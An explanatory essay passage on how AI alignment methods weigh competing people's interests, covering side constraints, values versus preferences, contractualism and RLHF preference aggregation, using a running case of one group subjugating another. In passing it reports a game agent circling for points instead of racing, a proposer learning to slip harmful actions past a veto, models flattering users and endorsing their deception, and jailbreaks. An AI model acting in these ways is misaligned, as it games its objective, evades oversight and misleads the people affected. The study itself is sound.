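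Barrington thinks the violation makes sense for someone with absolute duties, because Ronnie's uncertainty makes the risk of killing low enough to permit the shot, and Ronnie still has a reason to take it. But it also gives Ronnie a reason not to look in the chamber. An AI with this kind of limit could have a reason not to find out whether its plan would subjugate anyone, so designers would have to add a duty to investigate.

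Economists and philosophers often argue that anyone who violates such principles will accept a series of choices that is certain to leave them worse off. Barrington replies that these arguments judge people only by outcomes, whereas someone with absolute duties also cares about which acts she performs, so she makes no mistake in losing some value to keep a duty. This answers the charge of irrationality well, but when an AI keeps such duties, the people it serves still bear the loss.

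Training can reward a system for keeping to a limit as well as for good results. Suppose a system prescribes a painkiller that cures headaches but has a 50 per cent chance of killing the patient. Ordinary training would reward the system when the patient recovered and punish it when the patient died. Barrington would punish it for prescribing the drug even when the patient recovered. Another design has one part that proposes actions with a high expected reward and a second that vetoes unacceptable risks. The first part can learn not to propose actions that the second will veto. It can also learn to propose harmful actions that the second fails to detect, so the protection depends on how well designers specify and train the veto.

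### Omissions, other people's wrongs and conflicting rights

A ban on subjugating people limits what the AI does, but it may not require the AI to free people whom others already control. The ban stops the AI from imposing Rule on a society that starts at Equality, but if the society starts under Rule, the AI can obey the ban by doing nothing. A limit on outcomes would require the AI to end Rule whenever it could, which might mean using force against A.

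Nozick's side constraints sometimes require a system to allow more violations than would occur if it broke a constraint. If the only way to stop a militia from enslaving 40 people were to enslave five others, an AI that minimised the number of slaves would enslave the five, while an AI with a side constraint against enslaving people would refuse. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) contains written principles for a duty-based AI, under which the AI may not break a moral constraint even to prevent similar or greater violations by others.

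The reasons for an absolute limit in other cases also apply when breaking it would prevent worse wrongs, even though refusing can look like excessive concern for the AI's own innocence. A system that proposes to enslave five people for the sake of 40 may have misjudged the danger, or may be working for someone who wants the five enslaved. A ban without exceptions for preventing worse wrongs is also harder to exploit, because nobody can get the system to enslave people by inventing a threat.

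The same principles distinguish intending harm from merely foreseeing it, and distinguish among causing harm by omission, enabling it, redirecting it and accelerating it. These distinctions matter when A asks the system for help. If A wants B's labour, B's subjugation is a means to A's goal, so the principles forbid it. If A wants the valley where B lives and plans to confine B's members elsewhere, A could describe their confinement as a side effect, which the principles may permit. A limit against subjugation therefore has to cover foreseen results as well as intended ones.

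Rights can also conflict with each other. Bans on harming people seldom do, because the system can usually obey all of them by doing nothing. Guarantees of help conflict more easily. If two people need a medicine to reach the minimum level of health and there is only enough for one, the system cannot meet the guarantee for both. It then needs another rule, such as bringing as many people as possible up to the minimum.

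Some theories allow exceptions when keeping a right would be disastrous enough. If designers define disaster by a loss of total utility, they bring back the problem of large weights. In the strong case, Rule produces a net gain of 40 points for 100 people. In a society of 25,000 people with the same proportions, the gain would be 10,000 points, so an exception for gains of that size would allow Rule. An exception only for catastrophes such as mass death would not allow Rule just because the society was large, although A could still claim that a catastrophe was coming.

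### Who writes the limits

If the society votes on the limits, A's 60 members can outvote B's 40 and leave out a ban on subjugation, and if everyone has to agree, A can refuse the ban. Barrington thinks a few engineers have no right to direct a technology that could destroy lives and communities, and compares the limits on AI with those on elected officials, who may not do whatever they expect to be best. But if a few engineers write the limits, they are also deciding for everyone else, and developers have already begun to write such limits into their own systems.

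Designers could start from limits that people with very different values have already accepted. More than 170 states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, including many that disagree about religion and economics. Many of them violate it, so their membership is better evidence of what governments will endorse in public than of what they will do. Even so, A would find it harder to dismiss these rights as the opinions of one company.

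The limits will probably contain mistakes, because the people who write them cannot foresee everything a capable system might do. Barrington warns that a system forbidden to kill might instead make people so miserable that they kill themselves. Someone must therefore be able to correct the system. Barrington proposes that it have duties not to interfere with a shutdown button and to comply when someone presses it, so that the system would not resist correction even if it preferred to continue.

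Whoever can correct the limits can also weaken them. If group A alone controls the stop button and the text of the limits, group B is safe only as long as A leaves the limits in place. Designers could require both groups to approve any change to the protections against subjugation, while allowing either group to stop the system in an emergency. B could then veto the removal of its own protections, but either group could also block improvements or shut down a system the other depended on.

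## Aiming at values or agreed norms instead of preferences

The limits in the previous section stop an AI system from satisfying certain preferences, but the system still aims to satisfy the rest. Some philosophers and AI researchers would instead have it aim at people's values, or at norms that people agree on, and treat preferences only as evidence about these.

Suppose a woman turns down a better-paid job. Her choice reveals a preference for the job she has. A value is what she counted as a reason for choosing it. She may want to stay near her sick father, or she may think the other firm cheats its customers. Her preference is the same in both cases, but if her father dies, she might take the new job in the first case and would still refuse it in the second. A system given only her preference could not predict whether she would take it.

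### Six possible targets

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, set out in 2020 six things that designers might aim an AI system at:

1. Instructions. The system does what its user tells it to do, which can go wrong if it takes her too literally. One agent, trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.
2. Expressed intentions. The system does what the user means. This avoids excessive literalism, but the user may intend something cruel.
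3. Revealed preferences. The system does what her behaviour suggests she prefers. Behaviour also reflects addictions and adaptive preferences, and it reveals little about emergencies, which people seldom face.
4. Informed preferences. The system does what she would want if she knew the facts and reasoned well. David Hume thought that a person could meet both conditions and still want to harm others.
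5. Interests. The system does what is objectively best for her, for example by protecting her health. But theft can be in a person's interest, and this target does not settle how to trade one person's interests against another's.
6. Values. The system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it.

In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) draws on Gabriel to argue that the possible targets for alignment are distinct and serve different purposes. Gabriel prefers moral principles, partly because they can combine the other targets. For example, a principle might let users direct the system as they like unless doing so would harm someone else.

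Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral views can all accept, each for their own reasons. John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. For example, one person may oppose torture because she thinks human life is sacred, and another because of the pain it causes, but they can support the same ban. Gabriel does not want designers to look for the true moral theory and build it in. Even if they found it, they could not prove it to everybody, and a powerful AI system that followed it would impose it on people who reject it.

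People can agree on a principle and still disagree about what it means. In 2019 Anna Jobin and colleagues compared 84 documents on AI ethics and found that they converged on five principles, including justice and fairness, but differed substantially over what the principles meant and how to apply them. In the running case, A and B could both sign a declaration supporting fairness while A's members took it to mean that everyone should have the position that suits them.

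### The case against preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a detailed argument for changing the target. They call the usual approach "preferentist" and reject four assumptions behind it.

One assumption is that people act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function. But people make systematic mistakes, many of them from limited time and attention. They may also hold values that they cannot weigh against each other. For example, someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a prosperous one with no political freedom may have an incomplete ranking, which no utility function can represent. Li cites research in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

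In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, people make decisions in three stages. They evaluate the options by separate values, such as freedom and security, then weigh these values against each other as far as they can, and finally choose. A preference appears only at the second stage, so a system that starts from preferences misses the reasons behind them. Habits can replace these stages, but the model explains why the woman's refusal of a job is a poor guide to her later choices.

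A related assumption is that a rational AI system must maximise expected utility. Defenders often argue for this with a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off. Suppose a system cannot rank X against Y but prefers X to X minus a penny. It might swap X for Y, then Y for X minus a penny, and end up a penny poorer. It can avoid this by never accepting an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a rational system can have incomplete preferences, and can therefore leave hard choices to people.

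Even if every rational system did maximise expected utility, the theory would only cover how to pursue preferences and would not determine which ones are acceptable. A system that was perfectly consistent in pursuing A's wish to rule B would meet its standard.

A person's preferences change over time, differ between her work and her home life, and depend on what other people want and expect. This counts against the third assumption, that serving one person means matching her preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that developers do not use preferences in this way even now. Developers usually ask people rating a language model's answers which one is more helpful, truthful or harmless. The raters are judging by a standard, and may not be reporting what they would like for themselves. On this account, current training already aims at norms, although researchers describe it as aiming at preferences.

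Finally, preferentists assume that serving many people means maximising a combination of their preferences. Developers usually pool ratings from many people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that this pooling amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores options by their places in people's rankings. With two options, a Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote. If the 100 people in the running case rated answers by which outcome they preferred, training would favour Rule by 60 to 40. Pooling also causes errors when people apply a standard. If most raters fail to notice antisemitic tropes, the system will learn that such tropes are harmless.

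Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that no single AI could work out everyone's preferences and plan the world's production to satisfy them. This counts against perfect optimisation, but a rough attempt might still do some good. Their political objection is stronger. Every developer capable of building such a system answers to investors and governments, so none has much incentive to make it impartial, and whoever controlled it would have immense power.

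### Norms that fit a role

Instead of one system that serves humanity's preferences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many systems, each of which follows norms suited to its role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, which they sketch as follows:

- It does not assume that it knows what the user wants, or that what she wants in one setting holds in another.
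- When her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice but does not claim to know which is best.
- It respects her values, which can matter more than her immediate request, and does not manipulate them.
- It respects other people. If she wants to hurt someone out of anger, it may try to dissuade her, and it may refuse to take part.

Role-based norms offer some protection against subjugation. A system that matched the preferences of a member of A would help her impose Rule, but a good assistant would refuse. Role-based norms can also preserve differences that pooling hides. In Li's hospital example, nurses may concentrate on caring for the whole patient and doctors on accurate diagnosis, although both follow shared principles such as doing no harm.

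The AI system in the running case chooses between outcomes for a whole society, so its role is closer to a government's than to an assistant's, and A and B disagree about the norms for that role. Roles can also be unjust in themselves. On a plantation, a good overseer by the owner's standards kept the slaves at work. Norms for a role therefore protect B only if the role itself has to be justified to B. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept something like this, since they require AI systems that exercise power over people to follow standards that are legitimate as well as fair.

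They want "all relevant stakeholders" to negotiate the norms, which brings back the problem of deciding who counts. They suggest giving more influence to the people most exposed to harm, partly because those people tend to know more about the harm. In one of their examples, most users would enjoy a model that could produce copyrighted stories, but designers might let copyright holders veto this. By the same reasoning, B's members should be able to veto Rule. But the law already recognises the copyright holders' claim, and if A wrote the law, it might not recognise B's.

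Stakeholders may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make several suggestions for such cases:

- Designers can use norms that people would agree on in a hypothetical negotiation.
- If a system hardly affects outsiders, each party can run its own system.
- If systems do cause serious harm to others, the parties may still agree on minimum safety standards.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. This is plausible, since drivers with very different aims accept the same traffic lights. But none of the suggestions settles a dispute between A and B. If each group runs its own system, A's system can help A subjugate B, and a hypothetical negotiation needs a fallback point just as a real one does. They acknowledge that failed agreements can lead to conflict or exploitation and hope that people will negotiate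 to avoid the worst.

### What nobody could reasonably reject

Contractualist theories base moral rules on agreement. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Nobody needs to have actually agreed to anything. We test a principle by comparing individuals' objections to it with individuals' objections to the alternatives, without adding up the objections of a group.

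If we measure objections by the scores in the strong case, a member of B can object that she loses 5 points under Rule, while a member of A can object that he misses out on 4 under Equality. Her objection is stronger, so Equality stands, even though Rule had the higher total. The number of rulers no longer matters. If 1,000 people rule over one woman who loses 5 points, a ruler's objection is stronger than hers only if he would gain more than 5 points himself.

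If each ruler scored 12 under Rule, however, a member of A could object that Equality denied him 6 points. Scanlon would not measure objections by preference scores, and could answer that being under another's control gives a person grounds for rejection that no amount of comfort can match. This answer protects B, but it relies on a view about which reasons are good.

Gabriel has also worked with Geoffrey Keeling on an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that aiming a system at its users' intentions, or at being helpful, honest and harmless, neglects the need to justify its operation to the people it affects. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel, 2025) proposes instead aligning systems with principles that come from fair processes. Designers could use this account to criticise a system that obeys A perfectly if nobody has justified its conduct to B.

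A fair process still has to determine what counts as a claim. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness requires respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. A lottery that gives stronger claims better odds is one way to do this. If each group's claim in the strong case were as strong as its total stake, A's claim would be 240 and B's 200, and the lottery would impose Rule about 55 per cent of the time. If A had no claim to rule anyone, however much its members stood to gain, only B would have a claim.

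### Approximating an agreement

An AI system cannot bring the affected parties together to negotiate before every decision. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that it approximate the agreement rational parties would reach, with more effort when the decision warrants it. The system can save effort by simulating a negotiation, reusing the result of an earlier one, or settling many cases at once with a rule or with weights for each person's welfare.

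| How the system finds the agreement | For one case | Through welfare weights | Through rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People actually negotiate | A citizens' assembly discusses a policy | Health officials decide how to share out limited resources | A legislature passes a law |
| The system simulates a negotiation | It models what each person would say and accept | It works out how much weight an action would seem to give each person | It asks what would happen if everyone followed the rule |
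| The system reuses an earlier result | It follows a similar case | It applies weights from an earlier agreement | It applies a known rule |

To choose among these methods, Levine and colleagues suggest maximising

E[Δ*u₁*(*xₘ*) × Δ*u₂*(*xₘ*) × … × Δ*uₙ*(*xₘ*) − *C*(*m*, *xₘ*)]

Here *m* is a method, *xₘ* is the arrangement it leads to, Δ*uᵢ* is person *i*'s gain over what would happen without cooperation, and *C* is the cost of using the method. E is the expected value, taken because the system is unsure what people want. Without the cost, the formula is Nash's product of gains.

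Suppose a simple rule would give two people a gain of 2 each and take no effort to apply, while a simulated negotiation would find an arrangement that gives them 3 each. Multiplying the two people's gains gives 4 for the rule and 9 for the negotiation. If the effort of running the simulation counts as 3, its net value is 6, which is more than 4, so the system should run it. If the effort counts as 6, the net value is 3, so the system should follow the rule.

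Subtracting a cost makes this formula depend on the scale of each person's scores, unlike Nash's solution. If we multiplied one person's scores by ten, the products would be 40 and 90, and the simulation would be worth running even at a cost of 6. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as one possible way to make their proposal precise. They also report an experiment in which simple instructions could steer a language model towards more or less costly methods.

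They argue that contractualism avoids domination because no party imposes its view on the others. On their definition, an agreement must leave everyone better off than their best outside option and involve no deception, manipulation or coercion. The ban on coercion is essential because Nash's formula can select Rule when the baseline is a fight that A would win. To exclude Rule, designers must not use that fight as the baseline, even though it is what would happen without cooperation.

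Some of the approximations are also less protective than the ideal. Levine and colleagues suggest equal weights as a reasonable default when a system uses stored welfare weights, and note that maximising expected utility often gives similar results to contractualism. The results differ in the strong case, where equal weights lead to Rule, but Nash's formula leads to Equality if everyone would get nothing without a deal. A quick approximation may therefore fail in the cases that matter most to B.

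In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest centring the method on impartial deliberation. This would help if the parties had to set aside their bargaining power, since an impartial person would not accept one party's strength in a fight as a reason.

### Choosing from behind a veil

Rawls argued for maximin, the standard that favours the worst-off, using a thought experiment about impartial choice. In it, people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides both their place in society and their moral beliefs.

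Laura Weidinger and colleagues tested a version of this in 2023, in five experiments with 2,508 participants. They played a tree-harvesting game in which some players had much richer fields than others. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that could help the group. The assistant could either raise the total harvest, mainly by helping players who were already doing well, or give priority to the worst-off. Only some participants knew their own position when they chose.

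People behind the veil of ignorance more often chose to help the worst-off, and more of them mentioned fairness when explaining their choice. Their attitudes to risk and their politics did not adequately explain the difference. They were also more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, when changing it might have benefited them.

The experiments suggest that a veil can lead real people to choose more protective principles than they would out of self-interest. But the stakes were small and the choices did not involve one player controlling another, so the experiments are weaker evidence about how people would choose between Equality and Rule. A principle that favours the worst-off can also permit subjugation, as it did when one member of A had a painful illness that only B's labour could pay to treat. The veil would protect B more reliably if people used it to choose rights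 as well as shares of a harvest.

### Maps of values

In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed a way to collect people's values directly. A chatbot interviews people about how an AI model should respond in a difficult situation, such as a woman asking for advice about abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to and why, and summarises the answer as a value. Participants then judge, for pairs of values, whether someone who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. These judgments form a "moral graph", a network that links each value to those participants considered wiser.

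The researchers tried this with 500 Americans and three divisive topics. About 89 per cent of participants felt the process represented them well, and about the same share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not ranked the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although the researchers had not labelled anyone an expert.

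This is encouraging evidence that people who disagree about a topic can respect the same values. But the participants were considering a chatbot's advice, and none of them stood to lose their freedom. The method also depends on what participants judge to be wise. If A's members sincerely thought that people grow wiser by accepting their place, the graph could recommend obedience, and B's members might agree if they had adapted to Rule.

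Later work by Edelman and colleagues tries to address values that have bad origins. Philosophers call a concept such as "good" thin because it evaluates something without describing it much. "Cruel" is thick because it also describes what is bad about the thing. Li explains that Edelman and colleagues (2025) similarly call a value thin if it comes with little justification for why it should be a norm. A system that follows thin values may pick up norms that result from manipulation, addiction or unequal power. A thick model includes information about why a value deserves to guide people.

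A system with such a model could examine why B's members value obedience. If they value it because A punished their parents for disobeying, that is a reason not to treat obedience as a norm. The system still needs a standard for judging justifications, because A's members could offer a thick justification of their own, in which hierarchy keeps the peace and everybody has duties to those above and below them.

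Collecting values also takes time and organisation, which groups in B's position often lack, so Li warns that participatory methods could worsen existing inequalities. She also reports a 2024 study in which the rules discussed by historically disadvantaged groups in the United States differed from those of AI developers. Designers who did not consult such groups would miss these differences.

### Replies on behalf of preferences

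A preferentist can answer that all-things-considered preferences already contain people's values. The woman who turned down a dishonest employer preferred to do so because she values honesty. A 2017 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva complained that AI researchers often say "values" when they mean preferences, and warned about systems that learn to serve misanthropic users. One reader replied that people's preferences, except in cases of extreme narcissism, include the well-being of others, so a system that modelled them properly would not be as selfish as the post warned.

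This reply is right about many preferences, but a utility function leaves out the reasons behind them, and those reasons affect how the preferences might change. Learning about B's suffering might lead a man who believes that Rule benefits everyone to change his score, but not a man who enjoys giving orders. Preferentists could record preferences over far more detailed outcomes, including the motives involved, but the record would then contain much of what their opponents mean by values.

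Another reply is that nobody can observe a value. The moral graph relies on interviews and judgements about wisdom, and ratings of harmlessness are still choices between answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that preferences are evidence about values and can serve as proxies for them, but they disagree with preferentists about how to use this evidence. If raters prefer a flattering answer, that answer meets the goal of a preferentist system, whereas if the goal is helpfulness, the raters may have been mistaken.

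People's statements about their values can be unreliable, since people often fail to act on them. For example, members of A who praise equality might still vote for Rule. Actions are not always more reliable, because poverty or fear can prevent people from acting on their values. A system would have to weigh both kinds of evidence, and its designers would have to decide which to trust when the two conflict.

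The most serious objection to aiming at values is that it invites paternalism. A system could overrule people in the name of what they "really" value, much as it could by calling their preferences adaptive. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, and they acknowledge that their proposal carries this danger. They note that a system may contain hidden assumptions about the good life, push users towards a narrow set of values, and call this benevolence.

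Laukkonen and colleagues' remedy is to let people and communities choose what the system should help them become. Someone who wants to spend less time online could authorise it to remind her of this, and someone else could ask it just to follow instructions. They call the first arrangement consented guidance, in contrast to technocratic imposition, where others define a person's higher goals for her. This works well for a user who can change her mind, but less well for B's members, who may have adapted to Rule and consent to guidance out of obedience. If "communities" can choose, A might also claim to choose for the whole society.

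### Values that endorse hierarchy

Moving from preferences to values removes one route to subjugation. A system that needs a reason for what it does will not impose Rule merely because A's members would enjoy it. But many people have thought they had good reasons to rule others. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature and benefit from having a master. Defenders of caste and empire have appealed to order, duty and the improvement of the people being ruled. If designers aim a system at the values of a society where such views prevail, it will support the hierarchy, perhaps more firmly than a system that responded to changes in what people wanted.

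| | Aiming at preferences | Aiming at values or agreed norms |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Choices, ratings and reports of what people would choose | Reasons, existing norms, and real or simulated agreements |
| Treatment of disagreement | Combines preferences by a vote, a sum or a bargain | Looks for norms that each side can accept, and may use different norms for different systems |
| Treatment of hostile wishes | Counts them like any others unless designers filter them out | Rejects them unless a value or norm supports them |
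| Main way of failing | Satisfies a harmful wish that is widespread or strong enough | Follows values that endorse hierarchy, or an agreement whose terms favour the powerful |

Aiming at agreement protects B only if B is one of the parties, the baseline does not reward A for its strength, and there is some assurance that B's members can refuse. Scanlon's test provides much of this protection, because each person's objection counts and A cannot outvote B. However, people who believe in natural hierarchy will say that B's objection is unreasonable. To answer them, a contractualist has to start, as Rawls did, from the idea that people are free and equal, which believers in natural hierarchy have not agreed to.

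The content of norms can also rule out subjugation. Gabriel argues that egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI systems in some contexts. These norms require public justification, support for citizens' rights and particular attention to the worst-off. If B's members are citizens, Rule fails at least the last two requirements. Designers could attach the same requirements to a system that otherwise maximised preference satisfaction, and it would then reject Rule as well.

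## How current AI systems settle whose interests count

Developers of language models decide whose interests count when they train on human ratings and when they write rules for a model's behaviour. A few have also asked members of the public for advice. Each of these procedures combines people's views in some way and leaves some people out, though none resembles a vote between Equality and Rule.

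### What pooled ratings do to disagreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer fits one reward function to all the raters' choices, and the function has no information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. They prove that if every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, which here means the average share of comparisons each answer wins.

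One example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 of 100 users prefer other content by 1 point each, while the other 20 need the grant information and prefer it by 20 points each. Adding up the points favours the grant information by 400 to 80. But if everyone picks the answer they prefer, the other content wins 80 per cent of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to those choices scores it higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out. The reward gap would be the same if the poorer students stood to gain 2 points or 2,000, because the comparisons don't record how strong each preference is.

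Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted ranking matches average utility in some cases, such as when people's disagreements are equally spread out for every answer. But in general, no method can recover average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

The result also depends on which other answers the raters see. Suppose the raters in the running case compare Equality, Rule and a badly run version of Equality that everyone ranks just below the original. Rule beats each of the others by 60 votes to 40, so its average is 60 per cent. Equality loses to Rule but beats its inferior copy unanimously, so it wins with an average of 70 per cent. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, a Borda count can reject an option that would beat every other one head to head. The added copy helps B here, but a developer who added an inferior copy of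 Rule instead would help A.

Hidden context can also affect people outside the conversation. In one public dataset, some raters judged which answers were more helpful and others judged which were less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward functions on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The function trained only on harmlessness ratings scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7 per cent of these prompts, compared with 52.4 per cent for the one trained only on helpfulness ratings and 25.1 per cent for the one trained on both. Harmful answers often hurt people other than the user who asked for them, so pooling the two kinds of rating gives up some protection for outsiders in exchange for helpfulness to users.

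Their remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each answer and judge the answer by one near the bottom. An answer that some raters thought harmful can then no longer win just because others found it very useful. One version reduced the rate from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent without making the function any worse at judging helpfulness.

### How far the result can fall below average welfare

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst possible loss from learning in this way. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 2 means users may get only half the achievable average utility.

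They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people pick according to the Boltzmann formula, in which β measures how reliably they choose what they prefer. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.53 when β is 5 and 5 when β is 10. More reliable raters therefore make the problem worse. A rater who picks almost at random is still slightly more likely to pick an answer she strongly prefers, so how often she picks it gives some information about how strongly she prefers it, whereas the picks of a rater who always chooses her favourite show only how she ranks the answers.

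The mild case shows the same effect. With β at 0.1 on the original scale of points, members of A pick Rule about 52 per cent of the time and members of B about 38 per cent. Rule then gets 47 per cent of all picks, so Equality wins, as it does when the points are added up. Once β is above about 1.6, A's members pick Rule so reliably that it gets more than half of all picks. B's members already pick Equality almost every time, so they cannot express their objection any more strongly.

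Gölz and colleagues find that for large β, the distortion of standard training is at least about β, roughly twice the theoretical limit. Developers also usually keep the trained model close to the original, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the limit. It trains the model toward a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Even so, Gölz and colleagues call high average utility a minimal requirement, and in the strong case the outcome with the highest average is Rule.

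A good average can also hide a badly served group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list the developer chooses in advance, even if the groups overlap. The method uses information about each user to give different people different answers. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the best single choice for the worst-served group would have given its members 1.28 times the welfare they got under Nash learning. The new method reduced this ratio to 1.08.

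The 100 people in the running case have to live under one outcome, unlike coffee drinkers, who can each have a different coffee. The guarantee also covers only people who receive answers. If A's members use the system and B's do not, the system could serve every group of users well by helping them all rule over B.

### Results from real preference data

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes the same training as a lottery. It proves that, under its assumptions, a model trained on pooled ratings has the same average effect on people as one that picks a rater at random for each question and gives that rater's preferred answer. One assumption is that the training questions resemble those the model is asked in use. If the 100 people in the running case were reliable raters, the model would choose Rule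 in 60 per cent of cases. The result is an unintended version of the random dictator from the parliament of delegates.

The lottery and the Borda count are compatible because the Borda count determines which answer has the highest reward, while the lottery describes a model that still sometimes chooses lower-reward answers. If further training pushes the model to give only the highest-reward answer, Rule wins every time. Raters may then gain by lying about their preferences, whereas they gain nothing by lying when a random draw settles each question.

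Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual preferences from four sets of real choices. One set, Community Alignment, contains over 200,000 comparisons of language models' answers by more than 3,000 people in five countries. The researchers used data from the 2,387 people who had made at least 20 comparisons. They calculated how well each person would fare under different training methods. Pooled training, the random draw and maximising the sum of everyone's utilities each left some people worse off than a model that chose between answers at random. On average, the random draw lost 26 per cent of the achievable welfare in Community Alignment and 42 per cent in a set of choices about whom a self-driving car should spare.

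They also tested a harm floor, which means maximising the sum without letting anyone's welfare fall below a set level. Mathematically, this gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. It removed the worst results but lowered the average, and most of that drop came from a few people with unusual preferences.

Whether a harm floor gives B the minimum guarantee it needs depends on what counts as harm. One such floor requires that nobody do worse than under a random choice. In the strong case, a coin flip between Equality and Rule gives each member of B 3.5 points on average and each member of A 8. B's members do at least that well only if the chance of Equality is 50 per cent or more, and A's members only if it is 50 per cent or less. Only the coin flip satisfies everybody, so the floor allows an even chance that B is subjugated. It counts A's loss of the chance to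 rule as the same kind of harm as B's loss of freedom.

The calculations also measure only the welfare of the people who made the choices. In one dataset, survey respondents chose which of two patients should get a kidney. The calculations count a respondent who disagrees with the model's allocation as worse off, but they leave out the patient who doesn't get the kidney.

### Training for the worst-served group

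Some researchers have replaced the average with maximin, which ranks Equality above Rule in both cases. The method in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) works as follows:

1. The program sorts raters into groups whose picks resemble each other and fits a separate reward function to each group, repeating this until the groups settle.
2. At each step of training, it finds the group whose reward is currently lowest.
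3. It adjusts the model to raise that group's reward, then checks again which group is lowest.

In the experiments, a single reward function predicted the second group's picks correctly 70 per cent of the time when the two groups were the same size. When the first group was ten times larger, this fell to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing. By the second group's standards, the model's answers beat those of the original model 60 per cent of the time after maximin training, compared with 45 per cent after pooled training on the ten-to-one mixture. Part of that gain came from the data, because the maximin model learned from equal numbers in each group, and pooled training on equal numbers achieved 52 per cent. GPT-4, a language model, stood in for the raters and also judged the answers, so the experiments do not show how real minorities would fare.

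Later work suggests that focusing only on the lowest score can be a poor way to raise it. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) proposes giving more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. With its settings, if one group's past score is 0.8 and another's is 0.6, the second gets about 88 per cent of the weight. *APPA* (2026) also compares an adaptive rule with the minimum rule. The minimum rule often made scores at least as equal across groups as plain averaging did, but the worst-served group scored consistently lower than under the adaptive rule. This is probably because the minimum rule ignores all the other groups at each step, so the model learns less from the same data.

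Srewa and colleagues treat each country in an international opinion survey as one group and score the model on how well it predicts that country's answers. A persecuted minority is counted only as part of its country's average. Maximin training protects B only if the program treats B as a separate group, which it cannot do if no member of B is a rater.

### Who the raters are

Small groups of people rated the outputs of early language models. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and selected them partly for how well their judgements matched those of its researchers. Developers have generally published less about the raters of later commercial models.

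Academic datasets cover more people. For PRISM, released in 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. They recorded who gave each rating so researchers could see how the choice of raters changes the results. The conversations were almost all in English, and everyone in the sample could use a computer and had joined an online survey service.

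*PRISM-X* (2026) reports that participants in blind tests consistently preferred models trained on these ratings. But the training also made the models more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user, traits that do well in a short test but may do harm over months. A more diverse group of raters therefore doesn't correct a bias that raters share, such as liking to be told they are right.

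This bias also matters for people outside the conversation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the study of personal conflicts described in the first section, also found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human respondents did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. This is some of the most direct evidence of how models treat people who are neither users nor customers, and it suggests that models take the user's side too readily. The study does not show how much of this tendency comes from the ratings.

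Whether raters should resemble the public depends on what their ratings are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

- Extension. Raters apply the developer's own judgement to more cases than the developer has time for. The developer should pick people who think as it does, and may overrule them whenever it disagrees. The selection of InstructGPT's contractors fits this role.
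- Evidence. Raters help the developer find something out, such as whether an answer is true or whether most people would find it offensive. For the first question the developer needs experts, and for the second it needs a representative sample.
- Authority. Raters decide on behalf of the population, like a small legislature. Coyne thinks they can have this authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer agrees to be bound by them.

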